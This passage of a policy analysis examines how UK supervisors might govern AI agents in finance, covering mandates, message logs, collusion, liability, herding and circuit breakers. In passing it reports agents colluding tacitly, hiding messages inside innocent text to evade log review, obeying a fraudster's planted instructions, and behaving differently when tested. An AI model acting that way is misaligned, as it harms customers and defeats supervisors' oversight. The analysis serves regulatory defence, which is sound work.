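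It seems better to write a short protocol first, because agents will make payments whether or not open finance is ready. According to Mills, agents started 120 million transactions on the Chinese payment service Alipay in one week of February 2026. The protocol could begin with the mandate's basic contents and a way to cancel it everywhere at once.

### Disclosing that a counterparty is an agent

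Supervisors could require every agent to identify itself as an agent. A bank dealing with a customer's agent would then know that the customer may never see a warning on its website, and could send the warning to her directly. EU law requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI, but this does not help the bank, which needs to know when it is dealing with a customer's agent.

Disclosure costs little, but dishonest operators can ignore it. It would also not prevent tacit collusion, since the agents in the pricing experiments did not need to know what their competitors were. On an exchange, where traders are usually anonymous, the supervisor needs the information more than other traders do. European and British firms already have to identify the algorithm behind an investment decision when they report a trade. Supervisors could require these reports to name the agent's underlying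 model too, which would help them find groups of similar agents.

### Requiring a verifiable identity and mandate

A signed mandate would catch impostors, altered instructions and payments above the customer's limit. It would also make disputes easier to settle. British banks must generally refund payments that a customer did not authorise, and the mandate would show what she had authorised.

Checking a payment against a signed mandate would not catch a bad decision within the mandate's limits. If a fraudster's message persuades the agent to choose a fake savings account that appears to pay 5%, the signature, amount and date may all be correct. The bank still has to check the payee. A vague mandate such as "get me a better return" would make almost any payment look authorised, so supervisors should require mandates to state a maximum amount, an expiry date and a list of permitted products.

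A strict identity rule could also let large companies exclude competitors. If only Visa or Google could approve an agent, a small developer would depend on a possible rival. Any firm that meets the public standard should be able to get its agents approved.

### Logging messages between agents

Each agent could sign its messages and both firms could keep a copy, so that neither firm could change the record after a dispute. If a bank's agent told a customer's agent that 3% was its best rate while offering 4% to others, the log would show it.

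The US Justice Department's 1996 settlement after the Nasdaq case is a precedent for recording messages between agents. It required dealers to record a sample of their traders' telephone calls. Recording every message between agents would cost less than recording a sample of calls did then. Software, including the cross-firm detectors that Kurshan and colleagues propose, could search the logs for agreements on price.

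If agents collude without exchanging messages, message logs will contain no evidence of it. Agents may also hide a message inside an innocent one, for example through an agreed choice of words. Because agents often write about strategies they do not follow, supervisors need to compare the messages with prices and trades.

### Banning private channels between competitors' agents

The case for a ban rests on human behaviour as well as experiments. In 2015, four banks pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate the dollar-euro exchange rate. Their traders coordinated in a private chat room, and some called themselves "The Cartel". Agents could hold such conversations with many competitors at once.

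Banks have to negotiate with one another to trade, so a complete ban on messages between their agents would stop legitimate business. A better rule would allow the buyer's and seller's agents to exchange messages about a specific trade, over a channel that both firms log. It would forbid agents from discussing their firms' future prices or other customers with a competitor's agent.

Competitors could still share information through a common supplier. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a software company, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. Two banks that use the same pricing agent could share information in a similar way without communicating directly. The ban should therefore also stop suppliers from using one bank's private data to set a competitor's prices.

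### Testing agents together before they connect

Testing each firm's agent alone cannot show how two agents will react to each other. An independent laboratory could connect them in a simulated market, using the models and instructions the firms plan to use. It could repeat Tran and Yu's experiment by forcing one agent to undercut the other and watching the response. It could also check whether agents accept the first offer, obey hidden instructions or get stuck in a loop.

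Joint testing is the only one of these rules that could detect tacit collusion before it costs customers money. Its main problem is the number of tests. Twenty firms with one agent each form 190 pairs, and every update to one agent creates 19 new pairs to test. Supervisors could limit the work by requiring joint tests only in markets with few competitors, and by testing new agents against a standard set of opponents instead of every real one.

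The test itself could teach the agents to cooperate, so the laboratory should erase what they learned and give each firm only its own results. Passing the test would not guarantee how the agents behave later, because Fish and colleagues found that small changes in instructions had large effects on prices.

### Deciding who pays for a bad bargain

Most American states have adopted a uniform law under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviews their actions. AI systems are not legal persons in Britain, as Mills notes, so a contract made by agents binds their principals and not the agents themselves.

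A Singapore case shows how hard it can be to undo such a contract. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a trading program owned by B2C2 to sell ether to two other customers for about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that Quoine had no right to do so. The judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the program, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. That test suits a program with fixed rules but works badly for an agent that chooses its own price, because the programmer may have had no particular price in mind.

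A clearer rule would put the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. If a customer's agent puts £20,000 into a five-year account at 3% when the same bank offers an otherwise identical account at 4%, the customer loses about £200 a year.

| What went wrong | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The bank's agent falsely said that 3% was its best rate | The bank |
| The customer's mandate excluded five-year accounts, and the bank did not check it | The bank |
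| The agent's supplier changed its model without testing it, and the agent ignored better offers | The supplier |
| The agent worked as described, but the customer told it to accept the first offer above 2.5% | The customer, unless the bank breached its own duties to her |

Holding suppliers liable would require new law in some cases, because many will be outside the FCA's remit. Mills expects that without a clear rule, banks will protect themselves by asking the customer to confirm every step, which would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

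Liability would do little about agreements between agents that harm each customer only slightly. If two banks' agents keep currency fees 0.1% too high, a customer who exchanges £1,000 loses £1 and has no reason to sue.

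## Herding and market-wide safeguards

Agents can disrupt a market by selling at the same time, even without colluding or breaking any rules. Herding, in which many market participants trade the same way at once, can result even from limits that are sensible for each firm on its own.

Suppose 50 funds each hold £100 million of the same bond, and each has an agent that must sell a tenth of the holding whenever the price falls by 2%. If only one agent sells, its £10 million sale barely moves the price, so an examiner who visited any one of the funds would probably approve of its limit. But a 2% fall makes all 50 agents sell, putting £500 million of bonds on the market within seconds. If every £250 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, those sales lower it by another 2% and the agents sell again.

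The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* said of AI in April 2025 that firms' collective behaviour can threaten the financial system even when each firm manages its own risks well.

Herding can happen without AI. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, some hedge funds sold British government bonds that many of them held. The funds cut their net borrowing against these bonds by 21%, or £19 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Their sales amplified the rise in bond yields, although the market kept functioning.

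### How correlation adds up

Suppose 50 agents each buy or sell one unit, with equal chances. If they decide independently, most of their orders cancel out, and the typical net order (its standard deviation) is √50, or about 7 units. If every pair of agents has a correlation of r, the typical net order of n agents is

√(n + n(n − 1)r).

At a correlation of 0.3, two agents trade the same way 65% of the time instead of 50%, which quadruples the net order.

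| Correlation | How often two agents trade the same way | Typical net order, 50 agents | Typical net order, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 28 | 110 |
| 1 | 100% | 50 | 200 |

Adding participants normally makes a market steadier. If agents trade independently, increasing their number from 50 to 200 cuts the typical net order from 14% of all their orders to 7%. If the correlation between their orders is 0.3, the share falls only from 56% to 55%. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that a market is safe just because hundreds of firms trade in it.

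The agents' effect on prices also depends on how other investors trade. If pension funds are ready to buy whatever the agents sell, even a large net order may do little harm.

### Whether AI agents herd

Herding can mean that a trader ignores its own information and copies the crowd, or that many traders separately reach the same conclusion. The evidence on AI agents differs between the two.

Language models seem to copy other traders less than people do. In 2025, the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee used language models to repeat a classic experiment in which each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied on their own hints more than people had, but they copied earlier traders when their instructions guided them towards maximising profit. Such copying can be rational because other traders' decisions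 contain information.

This is reassuring only when agents have different information. Fifty agents that run on the same model and read the same news may have no private information, so they could all sell without paying attention to one another.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a type of market in which people often push prices far above an asset's fundamental value before a crash. The study tested six commercial models, both in markets where every trader used the same model and in a mixed market with four agents per model, according to *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025). Prices typically stayed near the fundamental value, but the agents' final portfolio values were more similar than people's, which suggests less variety in their strategies.

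That similarity is a warning sign, though it does not show that the agents traded at the same time. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date.

Ouyang and Sui (*Dissecting AI Trading*, 2026) found more human-like behaviour in a simulated auction. Their agents expected recent price movements to continue and tended to sell winning investments while holding on to losing ones. Changing the prompts made bubbles considerably larger or smaller. Expecting a fall to continue is particularly dangerous if many agents do it, because each round of selling gives them all a reason to sell again.

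Simulations with more agents have a different weakness. TwinMarket, also described in the survey of language models in finance, ran up to 1,000 agents, but its designers used the model to imitate known investor habits, including herding, so it cannot show whether agents would herd without being designed to. Researchers usually vary the agents by giving each one a description of a different investor, but Wang, Cao and Wei (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Utilities*, found that such descriptions control behaviour less reliably than explicit formulas for each agent's preferences. A simulated crowd may therefore be more or less diverse than its designers intended.

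The experiments give supervisors good reason to measure how similarly agents trade, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of how correlated agents' trades are in a real market.

### Dependence on a few providers

Agents on the same model will probably trade more alike than agents on different ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correlation between two agents' trades is 0.6 if they share a model and 0.1 if they don't. The typical net order from 50 agents is then 39 units if they all use one model and 23 if they are spread evenly over five. Using more models helps, but 23 units is still more than three times the figure for independent agents. The tests on software repairs also showed that different companies' models often share mistakes.

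The published figures on concentration cover all uses of AI, not just trading. In the 2024 British survey, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, and the top three cloud providers for 73% of the cloud providers named, according to Lewis Silkin (2024). In the 2026 survey, outside companies supplied 39% of AI systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material, according to Legal 500. For the highly material systems, 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms. A vendor can assure a bank that its model works, but the bank also needs to know how many of its competitors use it.

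A shared provider can also fail. If a model goes offline, every agent that uses it to quote prices stops quoting at once. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services led the Bank to warn firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software.

Britain's regime for critical suppliers deals with outages better than with herding. It is meant to manage the risks from a failure or disruption of a supplier's service, but one model's output could lead 50 funds to sell without any such failure or disruption. The Treasury had not designated any supplier under the regime by April 2026, though the House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of that year.

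### What the Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2026

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the whole financial system, found little evidence in March that firms were using advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk. Firms rarely used it for core lending, insurance or trading decisions, partly because they considered it too unpredictable. But the FPC expected the risks to grow, possibly quickly. It warned that a firm deciding whether to deploy agents may not consider the harm to others from more payment fraud or sharper market movements. It asked the Bank and the FCA to do further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

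Bank staff were studying both subjects in depth by July, when the Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The FPC thought firms might start to rely on AI for trading decisions if it outperformed their traditional models in tests. Like Breeden, the FPC asked whether the system could contain agents' collective behaviour, which would require "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms".

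In November, the FPC still thought firms made limited use of agents in systemically important functions. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

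The FPC also saw a danger that agents could speed up movements of deposits. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that legitimate agents acting for bank customers could accelerate bank runs, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Even without such agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day in March 2023.

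Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the FPC, said in November that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He stressed governance, transparency and compliance with existing rules rather than calling for new regulation. Those measures would improve each firm's control of its own agent, but that would not have helped the 50 funds in the example.

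### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

An asset manager had started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then rapidly resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

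The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange's automatic control then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.

The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they left few genuine bids. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The same could happen if many firms use their kill switches on trading agents at once.

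The seller's program was legal, but a British trader named Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing. American authorities said his spoofing had contributed to the crash, though how much is disputed.

### How circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far. The United States had one for the whole share market during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, but it didn't trigger because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%. Regulators later lowered the trigger and added pauses for individual shares.

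| Circuit breaker | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US shares, whole market | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | 15-minute halt, except near the end of the day |
| US shares, whole market | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Single US share | Price stays at the edge of a moving band for 15 seconds; the band is usually 5% either side for large companies | Five-minute pause |
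| Europe and Britain | Each exchange sets limits for what it trades | A pause, often followed by an auction |

A trading pause gives people time to find out what happened, correct mistakes and raise cash to buy. An auction then collects orders and sets a single price at which the most shares can trade, so the first seller after the pause does not push the price down on their own.

AI agents can reconsider within seconds, so they gain less from a 15-minute trading pause than people do. If 50 agents still run on the same model and see the same news when trading restarts, they may resume selling. The pause helps only if people use it to correct the agents or if buyers arrive.

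### A circuit breaker for faulty AI models

In her June speech, Breeden raised the idea of safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". She presented this as a question for research and did not propose a design. Any design would have to specify who can stop trading.

| Who | What they can see | Main difficulty |
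|---|---|---|
| The firm | Its own agent and positions | It cannot see that other firms' agents are doing the same |
| The exchange | Every order on its own market, immediately | It may not know which model produced an order, and the same shares trade elsewhere |
| The supervisor | Trades reported from many firms and markets | British firms have until the end of the next working day to report them |
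| The model provider | Requests to its model | It does not know the firms' positions, and a shutdown could cut off customers outside finance |

Of the four, only an exchange could respond to the whole market within seconds. The Bank's usual approach would be far too slow. Hall told Parliament in October 2025 that if the Bank saw a problem, it would tend to contact the firms first and then speak to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

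Authorities could make some decisions in advance. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests ready-made powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. The central bank might hold the powers related to financial stability. The post mainly discusses digital wallets that agents control, but an exchange could similarly have standing authority to refuse orders from a named model.

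Faults are also hard to recognise. An exchange could measure whether agents are selling together, but they may have good reason to. When a war begins, for example, a well-designed agent and a faulty one may both sell. False news makes faults even harder to recognise, because an agent that sold on a false report from a usually reliable source would be working as designed. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost almost 1% within minutes before recovering.

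Even if the exchange knew that a model was faulty, it would have to find the model's orders. Tags would help, but an order may carry no tag if a trader places it on an agent's recommendation. The agents may also include many of the market's buyers. If they supply 70% of the bids, refusing all their orders could make the fall worse by removing those bids.

An ordinary circuit breaker avoids all these questions because it stops everyone and responds only to the price. It therefore seems better to pause the whole market first and look for a faulty model during the pause. If investigators find one, then when trading resumes the exchange could refuse new orders from agents that use it, except orders that reduce a firm's risk.

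That arrangement would not cover markets without a central exchange. Dealers trade most British government bonds directly with their clients, so there is no single place to halt trading. When these bonds fell sharply in 2022 and pension funds had to sell them, the Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying bonds itself.

### Whether a known halt level draws trading forward

Critics of circuit breakers argue that investors who expect a halt will hurry to sell before it, which makes the halt more likely. This "magnet effect" could be stronger with AI agents, because they can all calculate how close the market is to the trigger and act within a second.

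The best-known example is the system China introduced on 4 January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market reached both levels that day. It reached them again on 7 January, with a minute or two of trading between the first halt and the closure. The regulator suspended the system that evening and acknowledged a magnet effect, in which investors rush to trade before a halt. But a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, which gave investors another reason to sell.

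Theory supports the critics of circuit breakers. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing model a market in which the prospect of a halt increases volatility and so makes the halt more likely. Evidence from individual shares is mixed. In 2003, Cho and colleagues found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower limit, which matters more in a crash.

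The American experience is more encouraging. The 7% trigger stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the index did not fall as far as 13% on any of them. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group included the exchanges that run the system, but the contrast with China also suggests that a wide gap between the trigger levels helps.

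The evidence supports designing circuit breakers carefully more than abandoning them. Exchanges could choose the exact trigger at random within a published range, such as a fall of 6.5% to 7.5%, so that agents could not race to trade before the market reaches a known level. Firms would find it slightly harder to plan, but they would still know roughly when to expect a halt.

### What supervisors would need to see

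Supervisors need records from more than one firm to measure herding. They need to know which orders came from agents, which models those agents use and how the agents respond to one another.

To measure herding during the day, an exchange needs each order to name the AI model behind it and the model's version. Naming the model in trade reports would help supervisors only afterwards. European and British exchanges must already be able to identify which algorithm created an order, but if 30 firms run agents on the same model, their orders carry 30 unrelated labels. Firms should also tag orders that people place on an agent's advice, though supervisors would find compliance harder to check.

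Each firm could give its supervisor a register of the models it uses, listing the provider and purpose of each. The supervisor could then work out each model's share of a market before anything goes wrong. The EU's DORA already requires firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and European supervisors used these registers to designate their first critical providers in November 2025. A register of models would need more frequent updates, since a provider can replace a version overnight.

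According to Legal 500, the FCA said in October that firms will have to report serious AI failures and near-misses under its existing rules for major incidents. If five firms report that their agents misread the same announcement, the FCA can warn other firms.

An ordinary stress test checks whether one bank could survive a shock. In the Bank of England's first system-wide exercise, which ended in 2024, about 50 firms described how they would respond to a market shock, then responded again after learning what the others had done. A second exercise, on private markets, was under way in 2026.

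The Treasury Committee asked for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreed that such tests are valuable but denied that the Bank of England was waiting to see what happened. The Bank was preparing scenarios for AI's effect on the economy and markets, and adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. These will not show how trading agents react to one another, so the Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which places language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers. The project could show which features of the agents' design cause herding.

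Supervisors would learn more from Project Logos if it eventually included the agents firms actually use. In a system-wide test, each firm could connect its agent instead of asking staff to predict what the agent would do. The organisers could then calculate the correlation between the agents' orders and repeat the test with a different mix of models. But Breeden noted that some models behave differently when tested, so supervisors should compare the results with tagged orders from real markets.

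### Supervisors that use AI themselves

The Mills review proposes that the FCA use AI agents itself, which is appealing because nobody could read millions of tagged orders a day. An agent could look for models that are gaining market share, compare incident reports from hundreds of firms and pass unusual patterns to staff.

The Bank of England uses AI to help forecast economic growth and bank distress, and is exploring the use of language models to extract data from firms' documents. Breeden has suggested going further with a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system that could show how its participants affect one another.

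Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, explain why AI may be least useful to authorities in a financial crisis, when they need it most. Crises are rare and differ from one another, so AI has few examples to learn from, and the authorities' own objectives are unclear and can change. Danielsson and Uthemann still expect AI to take over increasingly important tasks, because it is cheap and performs well in normal times. Supervisors could therefore come to depend on it without deciding to.

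The danger is greater if supervisors use the same models as the firms. Suppose 30 funds' agents treat a type of bond as easy to sell because the model they share overestimates how many buyers there would be in a crisis. A supervisor's agent that runs on the same model may make the same mistake and fail to flag the risk in the funds' holdings. An outage at the model's provider could also disable the firms' agents and the supervisor's monitoring at the same time.

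The FCA could reduce this risk by using a different provider from the one that dominates the market, although different models may still share errors. Ordinary software can do some of the most important checks without a language model, such as adding up orders by model and calculating how closely they move together. Staff should practise working from these figures with the AI switched off.

Supervisors who test their systems on past crises may overestimate how well those systems would detect new ones. A language model was probably trained on many accounts of the 2010 flash crash, so it might recognise that crash in old market data but miss a new kind. Invented crises that are not in any model's training data would make a fairer test.
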